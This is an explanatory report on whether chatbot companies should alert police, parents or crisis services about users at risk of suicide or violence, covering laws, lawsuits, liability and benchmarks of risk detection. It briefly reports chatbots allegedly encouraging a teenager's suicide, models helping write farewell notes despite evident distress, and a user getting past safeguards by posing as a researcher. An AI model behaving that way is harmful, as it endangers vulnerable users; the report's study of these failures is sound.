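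To support its claim, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. Under an order dated 13 August, he was released with an electronic tag and barred from approaching his son.

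If those 54 days were consecutive, police arrested him around 20 June. That would put his referral in the previous quarter, so it would not be one of the 200 that OpenAI used his case to illustrate. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what he was responding to or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

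The Brazilian case also shows that a referral may have to pass through several agencies. A route through the FBI and a foreign ministry can work for a plan that someone discusses for weeks, but it would probably be too slow for a user who is about to take an overdose. If OpenAI began to refer self-harm cases, it would need faster local routes and far more staff. It now refers about 15 people a week for violence, and it estimates, using software, that about 1.2 million a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

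OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and it may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. This may stop the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but like a ban, it also removes one place where the user might have accepted help.

### Other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, set their own rules, so OpenAI's steps don't show what these companies do. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz had found no company that referred self-harm cases to police, which is the closest thing to a known common practice.

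Privacy policies describe what a company is allowed to do, so they do not settle what it actually does. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, quotes a clause from Meta's that lets the company share information with law enforcement if it believes this is reasonably necessary to deal with fraud and other illegal activity. Under OpenAI's Trusted Contact page, OpenAI may also share information about the trusted contact arrangement with authorities where necessary to protect safety. Neither clause commits the company to call anyone, and a suicidal user cannot tell from either one whether it will.

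## What the law requires of chatbot operators

No chatbot law enacted in the United States by the autumn of 2026 appears to require a company to call the police or send help to a user in danger. The state laws require companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, mainly by pointing the user to a crisis line. Federal law lets a company do more in an emergency, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that OpenAI should have.

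### What the state laws have in common

By June 2026, eleven states had passed laws on consumer chatbots and Hawaii was about to. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the basic structure the twelve laws share, which is a short set of rules for all users and extra protections for minors. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm and make reasonable efforts to refer the user to a service such as 988.

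Laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, while those in Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. If a user in Connecticut keeps expressing such thoughts after a first referral, the operator must refer them to mental-health services in line with clinical best practice (Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026)), though the user still decides whether to contact anyone.

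The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) is the best evidence that no state goes further. It has a code for emergency reporting to law enforcement, and in late August none of the 16 enacted laws it listed had that code. The tracker covers only laws written specifically about chatbots, so a broader statute could impose a duty that it doesn't list.

The laws are vague about when operators must make a referral. Several require "evidence-based methods" of suicide detection without defining them, and Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*). In Washington and Connecticut, a guess about a user's mental state can count as protected health data, so privacy law may restrict the analysis that a chatbot law requires.

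### A worked case: California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Legislative staff think general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify.

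Suppose a woman in Sacramento tells such a chatbot that she has taken an overdose. The operator must show her a notification that refers her to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also already have a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must have published the protocol's details online.

SB 243 doesn't require the operator to do anything more for her, such as find out where she is, have an employee read the conversation or check whether she called. The operator would have to give the same notification to a user who mentioned a passing thought of suicide.

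SB 243 also requires operators to report to the state annually, starting in July 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family could sue under this law if a company showed no crisis referral, but probably not if it showed one and didn't call anyone. The law leaves other legal claims open, so the family could still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

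### What changes for children in 2027

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The legislators who wrote the bill described it in similar terms in *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release.

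The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is looser. When an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child that it is doing so, unless notifying the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a direct way to connect with 988 or a similar helpline. An operator can therefore comply by offering a working 988 button, without notifying anyone.

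An earlier, stricter version required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm (California Legislature's *SB 1119*).

Operators have a firmer duty once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. They must then notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These duties begin on 1 July 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue if failures in the crisis protocol cause actual harm.

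An operator that does not determine its users' ages must treat them all as children for this purpose, so some adults will get the same protections.

### The pause that California did not adopt

Assembly member Gail Pellerin's AB 1988 would have put a human reviewer into the process. In its first version, the chatbot would have stopped talking for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated a threat of harm. The amended text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), replaced the timer with human review:

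1. The first time the operator's system detected a "credible crisis expression", the chatbot would show 988's contact details, encourage the user to seek human help and warn that a second one would pause the conversation.
2. If the system detected another within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying and display a similar message.
3. A human moderator would read the user's statements in context, choose a course of action under the operator's published policy, and record the reasons. The chat could not resume before then.

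The policy could include suspending the account or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but the bill did not require operators to notify anyone.

The review would have caught some of the software's mistakes before they led to a visit. It might also have been affordable. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate live in the United States, and 12% of those live in California, that is about 14,000 Californians a week. Reviewing all of them at five minutes per person would take 30 full-time reviewers. The bill's definition was wider than OpenAI's because it included a mere "desire" to harm oneself, but only people who repeated themselves would have needed a review.

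The bill's design also had serious flaws. It counted statements without considering their severity, so a user who reported an overdose once would get a warning, while one who twice expressed a wish to be dead would be referred to a reviewer. It set no deadline for the review, which could leave a person in crisis shut out of the conversation for hours. Users would also learn from the warning that a second honest disclosure would end the chat.

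Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a California nonprofit that runs a crisis line, sponsored the bill. A cable and broadband association objected that it covered too many chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly, but three Senate committee hearings in June were cancelled at Pellerin's request. By late August, Gluck and Fryc listed it as inactive. It was not among the bills Newsom signed in September, and Adam's Law contains neither the pause nor the compulsory human review.

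### Proposals that pull in different directions

Virginia came closer to requiring a call. State senator Tara Durant's SB 796 would have required operators of widely used chatbots to try to notify emergency services or police within 24 hours of learning that a user faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the Virginia Public Access Project, a nonprofit that tracks state politics (VPAP, 2026). That deadline is far too long for an overdose, but it would still have put pressure on companies to report. The bill stalled in a House committee, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

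The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Kelly and Justice, follows the states' approach. Despite its title, its crisis rules cover users of any age. A chatbot that detects suicidal thoughts, a threat to others or a medical emergency would have to refer the user to emergency services, a human professional or a crisis line, but the company would not have to contact any of them itself. The bill restricts what companies may do with conversations, but allows disclosure necessary to protect against "imminent harm".

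*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill that three advocacy groups wrote for legislatures to copy. According to its summary, it would prevent companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. Taken literally, that wording would outlaw urgent reports that the federal bill allows, such as one about a user on his way to kill someone.

But the operative clause only stops a government body from compelling a company to hand over chats without a wiretap warrant, which is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. A company could apparently still share them voluntarily. The two proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to, but if a legislature enacted the broader protection described in the summary, OpenAI could no longer make law-enforcement referrals as it does now.

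### The therapist's duty to protect

People who want companies to report dangerous users often point to the duty of therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman who was easy to identify. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

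In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited this liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and let therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states' rules vary, and in 1999 the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt a duty to warn.

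The duty does not clearly apply to a software company. American law usually imposes no obligation to rescue a stranger or to control what another person does. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company has not examined the user or agreed to treat them, and it often does not know their real name.

The precedent is even weaker for suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenspoon* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a patient who later killed herself. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court found that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. A general chatbot looks more like the church counsellors than the psychiatrist, but its operator, unlike a church, sells a product to millions of people.

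A court could still extend the law by applying an older principle that anyone who takes on the job of protecting another person must do it with reasonable care. Lawyers could argue that a company takes on that job once it scans conversations for danger, has staff review them and tells the public it does so. The same argument might discourage companies from reviewing conversations at all.

### What a company may disclose in an emergency

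The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. But a provider may give the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury to "any person" requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the Act does not stop OpenAI from referring suicidal adults to police, which the company has chosen not to do.

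Congress wrote the Act with services like email in mind, and courts have not settled how it applies to a conversation with software. If the Act does not apply, its ban on disclosure does not either, and the company has to look to state privacy law and its own promises to users.

If it does apply, it makes it easier for a company to share what a user wrote with police than with many gentler responders. The emergency exception allows disclosure to government bodies, such as a 911 centre, a police department or a county's own mobile crisis team. It does not clearly allow disclosure to a parent or friend, or to the nonprofits that run most 988 centres and many crisis teams. The company can share the messages with any of them if the user consents, which is a legal reason, in addition to the ethical ones, to ask for consent in advance.

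Canada's federal privacy law for businesses is broader on this point. It lets a company disclose personal information without consent to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must promptly tell them in writing that it did so. Neither country's rule requires the company to disclose.

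### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They mainly claim that the product was dangerous, but they also asked the court to order OpenAI to alert emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

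State governments have focused on the product and how OpenAI presented it. Florida sued the company in June 2026 and eight other state attorneys general followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, and that the chatbot assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI could address much of this with better replies and more honest marketing, without calling anyone for help.

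The Tumbler Ridge cases bear more directly on escalation. The Government of British Columbia has hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to explore holding OpenAI liable for not telling police about the attacker. Several victims' families have already sued in federal court in California. If the families win on the ground that OpenAI should have told police, companies will have a strong reason to report threats of violence. The ruling would not necessarily extend to suicide, where courts have been more reluctant to require a warning.

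### Would liability lead to too many calls?

If a company must pay when it stays silent and a user dies, but not when a visit it requested goes wrong, its cheapest policy may be to report almost everyone. A simple model shows when this happens. A company that cares only about cost will make a report if:

chance that the user dies × damages for staying silent > cost of making the report + expected damages for harm the visit causes

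These estimates use damages of $10 million for a death and $100 in staff time per report. If a quarter of visits end in an involuntary hospital stay, as in Indianapolis, and each stay costs $8,400, as is typical in Allegheny County, making the company pay for those stays would add $2,100 to the average cost of a report. Police killings, at five per million calls and $10 million each, would add only $50, so the table omits them.

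| What the company pays for | Reports if risk of death exceeds, when families always win | Same, when families win one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time only | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Staff time and hospital stays | About 1 in 4,500 | About 1 in 450 |

Sam Altman's most pessimistic guess implies that about one in 800 of the users in OpenAI's weekly estimate might die that week. A company that paid only for staff time would report the average flagged user in either column. Having to pay for hospital stays would change its decision only if families usually lost their lawsuits. The one-sided rule therefore encourages too many calls, but making companies pay for the harm they cause would not always correct this.

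The law already tends towards this imbalance. A provider that relies in good faith on the emergency exception appears to have a complete defence to civil suits. A person hurt by police would also have to show that the company, not only the officers, was to blame. The model bill by Winters and colleagues might correct this, because it would make companies liable for any injury they cause a user through the chatbot, even if they took all reasonable care. It is unclear whether that includes an injury during a welfare check.

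So far, chatbot companies have not made large numbers of emergency calls about suicide. OpenAI still appears to make none about adults, more than a year after the Raines sued it. Public anger over Tumbler Ridge may have influenced its looser criteria for violence as much as the threat of damages did. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit calls, since people may stop using a chatbot that sends police to their homes.

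Liability could also lead companies to help too little. A company can reduce its legal risk by banning distressed users, refusing to discuss suicide or scanning less. Adam's Law requires a response to an imminent threat only once the operator "determines" that one exists, and Virginia's bill depended on what the operator knew. Under both wordings, a company benefits from not finding out, although other rules that require detection limit its ability to do this.

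Experience with therapists is another reason for caution. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that therapists' mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single statistical study of a different profession, but users who fear a report can withhold their thoughts from a chatbot just as easily.

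Hanson suggests that lawmakers clarify safe harbours, rules that protect a company if it follows set steps. A safe harbour would have to protect a careful, documented decision not to call as firmly as a decision to call, to avoid encouraging needless calls.

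## How well AI systems recognise imminent risk

Leading chatbots now usually notice when a user talks openly about suicide, but they are less consistent at judging how serious the danger is. Applying a rule about imminent risk is harder still, because it requires predicting who will act within a short time. The main tests of 2025 and 2026 do not show that software can do this, and clinicians can't do it reliably either.

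Recognising imminent risk involves noticing it, grading it and predicting what the person will do. If a woman tells a chatbot at midnight that she doesn't want to be here any more, noticing means understanding that she may be talking about suicide rather than her job or her town. Grading means working out whether she has a passing wish to be dead or a plan for tonight. Predicting means judging whether she will act before morning. Software that notices every such message could still be poor at identifying who needs an ambulance.

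### Noticing suicidal talk

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for each conversation and decided what a good reply to it should contain, mostly by rewriting lists that a model had drafted. Three AI models then marked the replies by majority vote.

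The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis, and the best met 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model from Meta, met only 20.2%. Yet it was also one of the three judges on a panel whose marks agreed well with clinicians' marks. This hints that a model may do better when asked specifically to look for signs of recognition than when chatting with a user.

Most models were worse at acting on a crisis than at recognising it. Even when a model met every criterion for identifying the crisis, it missed at least one step towards getting the user help in 35.3% of conversations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reported the same pattern, apparently from this study. The gap is less alarming than it sounds, because 94.5% of the 200 such conversations that Rein and colleagues checked offered some route to human help,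 though often an incomplete or generic one.

Chatbots are worse at recognising distress when it is less explicit. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently missed other mental-health conditions in teenagers.

All these tests grade what the chatbot writes to the user. Separate software flags conversations for OpenAI's reviewers, and outsiders can test it only by its effects, such as whether a parent receives an alert. A chatbot could therefore answer a suicidal user well while this software fails to flag the conversation, or the reverse.

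The best public evidence about a separate detector comes from Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental-health support. The detector uses a fast model to flag any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, then a slower language model to check the flag. If the second model confirms the flag, the user sees a banner with crisis resources.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A second AI model checked each one for suicide and self-harm content, and psychologists read conversations that it had flagged but Ash's own detector had not. They found three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury where the user got no crisis resources, and no such case involving suicide risk. Those three were 0.38% of the conversations the second model had flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790.

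That is a good result, but the true number of misses could be higher because nobody read the conversations that neither system flagged. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. People come to Ash to talk about their mental health, so detecting risk there is easier than picking out a suicidal user among people asking for recipes and computer code. The audit counted a case as handled if the user saw crisis resources, and it did not test whether the detector could tell an emergency from less urgent distress.

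### Grading the danger

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, came closer to testing that. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, had an AI model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. The character had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the 960 conversations, and an explicit plan in the other half. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to assess whether the chatbot's replies matched the seriousness of what the character disclosed.

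| System | Danger fully recognised, thoughts only | Danger fully recognised, explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% |
| Three Character.AI characters | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% |

Most of these systems were worse at recognising risk once a user described a plan. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because a conversation could not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one message about planning or acting, and such messages mostly arise when the character has a plan. Six experts approved the definitions, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 also comes from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 got the best marks, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour some companies.

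Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply either. Grok 4.3 recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of such conversations, at 10%, although it was worse at recognising plans.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the figures for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 are not for their latest systems. The newer models may not do better on every measure. In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, with 88.4% of the weighted criteria, while the newer Muse Spark 1.3 got 84.9%.

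DistressBench also found that average scores barely changed with urgency, ranging from 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves to 71.9% for users already doing so. Companies therefore cannot assume that a chatbot will respond more fully as danger grows.

AI systems seem to have the most trouble recognising intermediate levels of risk. PsyPost describes a study led by Ryan McBain of RAND, in which chatbots' handling of suicide-related questions matched experts' ratings when the risk was very low or very high but varied a good deal in between. OpenAI also said in August 2025 that content it should have blocked usually got through because its classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

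Clinicians don't agree perfectly on these cases either. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between clinicians to validate VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots. AI models played users at different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Six clinicians took part, with three independently rating each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, spoke supportively and respected the limits of being an AI.

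The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. An AI model can therefore apply these rules to a transcript about as consistently as clinicians do, which makes large-scale testing practical.

The study validates the grading of chatbots, not the assessment of people. Bentley and colleagues asked the clinicians how realistic the simulated users were and what level of risk they seemed to show, and the results were mixed. Even professionals reading the whole conversation did not always recognise the intended level of risk.

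OpenAI also found disagreement among its clinicians in 2025, when they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A company that measures its software against expert opinion has to decide how to handle such disagreements.

### Predicting an attempt

None of these tests can show whether software predicts suicide. The users in DistressBench, VERA-MH and the Singapore study are invented, so they have no later outcomes to check a prediction against. The Ash audit used real people's conversations but didn't track what happened to those people afterwards.

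Saltz and Leibowicz explain that, to judge risk, clinicians combine what a person says with circumstances such as isolation, a recent loss or access to a gun, and often structure their questions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially an earlier attempt or self-harm. Most AI systems don't have that history unless the user provides it.

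Even with all this information, long-run prediction is weak. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If those deaths were spread evenly over two years, about one high-risk person in 3,000 would die each week. Deaths may well cluster soon after a crisis, but classifying someone as high risk is still far from predicting that they will die that night.

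A clinician's label of low risk can also be wrong, because the person may soon act on thoughts they never expressed. Risk also changes, sometimes within a single conversation, so a judgment that is accurate at midnight may be wrong by 1 a.m.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suicide is rare among the people who use a chatbot in a given week, which limits what even an excellent detector can do. The calculation below illustrates this with a hypothetical detector and Sam Altman's rough estimate of the number of deaths. Altman started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week (Fortune, 2025).

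Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, of whom 1,500 will die by suicide that week. A detector has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99% of the people who will die. It also has 99.9% specificity, so it correctly leaves alone 99.9% of everyone else. Then:

correct flags = 1,500 × 0.99 = 1,485

false flags = 799,998,500 × 0.001 ≈ 800,000

share of flags that are correct = 1,485 ÷ (1,485 + 800,000) ≈ 0.2%

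That share is the detector's positive predictive value. The detector wrongly flags only one ordinary user in a thousand, but ordinary users outnumber those who will die by more than half a million to one, so there are far more false flags than correct ones.

Now suppose that trained staff read every flagged conversation. They keep 90% of the true cases and reject 95% of the false ones.

| Stage | People who will die that week | Other people | Positive predictive value |
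|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | About 800 million | 0.0002% |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,485 | About 800,000 | 0.2% |
| Kept after human review | About 1,337 | About 40,000 | 3% |

Human review raises the share of flags that are correct from about one in 540 to one in 31. But it also dismisses the flags for about 149 people who will die, in addition to the 15 whom the detector missed. Without human review, the detector would be right half the time only if it raised just one false flag for every 540,000 users.

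The example is optimistic in several ways. The imaginary detector flags about 800,000 people, so it would have to pass over at least a third of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's weekly estimate, yet almost never pass over someone in danger. The example also assumes that all 1,500 give ChatGPT some sign of their intentions, although some would never mention them. And it treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent of the software's, although both judge the same words and may make the same mistakes.

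The number of deaths may also be too high. If the 1.2 million people died at the rate Litman gave for people at high risk, about 400 of them would die each week.

But counting only deaths makes the detector look worse than it is, because imminent risk includes attempts that people survive, and those are worth preventing too. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30,000 users attempt suicide each week, 20 times as many as die, and that the detector and the reviewers are as accurate at finding attempts as deaths. The detector's positive predictive value then rises to about 3.6%, and to 40% after review. A company that quotes such a figure should therefore say whether it is counting deaths, attempts or suicidal talk.

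Many people wrongly flagged as being at imminent risk would still be thinking about suicide, without being about to act. A kind reply and the number of a crisis line would be useful to them, while a police visit could do harm. An alarm can therefore be reliable enough to justify offering that number but far too unreliable to justify sending police. How likely the danger must be before a company acts without consent is a separate question.

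### What makes an alarm more credible

New evidence changes the odds in proportion to how much more often it appears in true cases than in false ones. In the example, 30 false cases remain for every true one after review, so further evidence would have to be 30 times as common among the true cases as among the false ones to make the odds even.

A clear statement that an attempt is in progress could well be strong evidence of imminent risk, because the system then has to find out whether something has already happened rather than forecast it. A user who describes an intention to die, a planned time and means within reach also gives much better evidence than one who says that life is pointless. So does a user who mentions an earlier attempt, although many people with that history are not in danger on any given night.

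The easiest way for an AI system to get better evidence of risk is to ask the user. VERA-MH treats at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts as best practice when a user shows signs of risk. The 988 Lifeline's question about whether the person has harmed themselves that day would also work. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites research that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, which offers some reassurance to companies that fear planting the idea.

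In their own experiment in July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees role-played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness, a stressful event and an earlier suicide attempt. They judged 829 replies from one model, OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI had released that spring. As the disclosures accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. It also often failed to name the risk.

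A chatbot that withdraws at that point learns less just when more information would help. However, each message added one risk factor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. The finding also may not hold for newer models, since OLMo-2-32b was about as capable as GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones far outperform.

Sentio's *Original Research*, in which a related team of clinicians compared six general-purpose models of the time, found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further conversation. Sentio leaves open whether that is safer than stopping and firmly directing the person to human help, but continuing the conversation is clearly better for detecting risk alone.

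### What misleads the software

Fiction causes both false alarms and missed danger. A novelist may write a convincing suicide note for a character, and a person in danger may ask for help with a "story" that is about themselves. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing, farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the material, so a hotline number in a reply doesn't prove that the model recognised the danger.

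Some users disguise their intentions. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a writer who got past a chatbot's safeguards during a suicidal period by denying being suicidal and claiming to be a student doing research. Altman suggested refusing such questions even from people who are writing a story or doing medical research, according to ConsumerAffairs. Refusing could keep dangerous information from a user, but it wouldn't help the company identify which users are in danger.

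Dark humour and song lyrics are an obvious source of false alarms. The main benchmarks can find missed cases, but they can't measure how often a joke or lyric would trigger an alarm, because every conversation in DistressBench involves somebody in distress and every character in the Singapore study is suicidal.

VERA-MH includes users with no risk, but it classes a false positive as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". That rating is fair when the result is an unnecessary hotline number, but it would be wrong for a system whose false positives send police to the user's home. A chatbot's good score on VERA-MH is therefore not evidence that the same model is safe to use for dispatch.

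There is also a gap in the evidence on dialect. Liao and colleagues designed their characters for Singapore, where people mix English with other languages and use Singlish, a local variety. They warn that models trained mainly on American or European material may respond differently to these language cues. Their study had no matching characters who wrote in standard English, so it can't show how large any effect is. DistressBench is only in English and assumes American crisis services. A company with users worldwide can't assume that an error rate measured on American English holds elsewhere.

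A filter may also react to tone more than to danger. One model in DistressBench returned no response in 7.5% of conversations overall, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. An escalation system that used the same filter would raise alarms far more often for agitated users than for users planning suicide.

Risk is hard to recognise in long conversations because a request can look harmless unless it is read alongside something the user wrote much earlier. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers a test of six leading models by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the signs were subtle or built up over time. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single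 exchanges and 68.5% on conversations that mostly had three user messages. Rein and colleagues could not establish why scores were lower in the longer conversations, partly because clinicians agreed little better than chance on which turn had gone wrong.

OpenAI's own figures show progress, but they depend heavily on the test. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means the score rose by half, it can't have been higher than 67% before, so the later test was presumably harder or measured something different. The improvement for threats to other people was only 16%, although those are the cases that OpenAI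 refers to police.

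## Consent rules for adults and minors

An AI company should normally get an adult user's consent before telling anyone that the user is suicidal. The clearest exception is when a suicide attempt is already under way. A child's refusal carries less weight, so a company will often tell a parent anyway, but it needs someone else to contact when the parent is the danger.

### Four steps before overruling anyone

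1. **Tell users beforehand.** Before any crisis, the company explains who may read a conversation, whom it may contact and what would lead it to do so.
2. **Ask when danger appears.** The chatbot asks directly about suicide, and whether the user will accept help.
3. **Offer choices.** A user who won't phone a crisis line may agree to text one, message a friend or put the pills out of reach.
4. **Only then consider acting against a refusal.** The company tells the user what it is about to do, unless telling them would add to the danger.

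If somebody has already taken an overdose, the middle two steps may have to fit into a single message.

OpenAI handled disclosure badly in August 2025, when it mentioned partway through a long blog post that it might report threats against others to police. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, collected angry responses, including fears that the reporting would spread. Saltz and Leibowicz found that chatbots gave users no way to consent to the use of sensitive health data.

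Users seem to want candour about this. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had a recent mental-health concern and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of seven qualities of a chatbot's replies, participants rated honesty about uncertainty highest, transparency about the limits of privacy second, and emotional warmth lowest.

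The survey also suggests that the third step needs more than a list of phone numbers. One participant was afraid to tell a professional because nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's, if she went into hospital. Someone in her position might refuse to call a crisis line but still accept other help. A chatbot could ask what makes the call hard, help her find a relative to stay with her husband, and explain that most calls to 988 don't lead to an in-person visit.

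### What people in distress say they want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the previous year, to rank six replies to a message from a user who was thinking about killing themselves and partly wanted to do it. The favourite reply acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

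The researchers then calculated a score for each person:

score = average rank of the three replies that kept talking − average rank of the three that offered resources or a human

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means the person preferred resources or a human. The score ranges from −3 to +3.

| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
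| Two or more markers of higher risk | +0.07 |

Support for a handoff was therefore weakest among the people most likely to need one. But their score was near zero, which means they were evenly balanced on average, and does not show that people at high risk reject outside help. The score also groups a hotline number with a live human, and none of the six replies involved sending police. The question was also hypothetical, and people may want something different in a real crisis.

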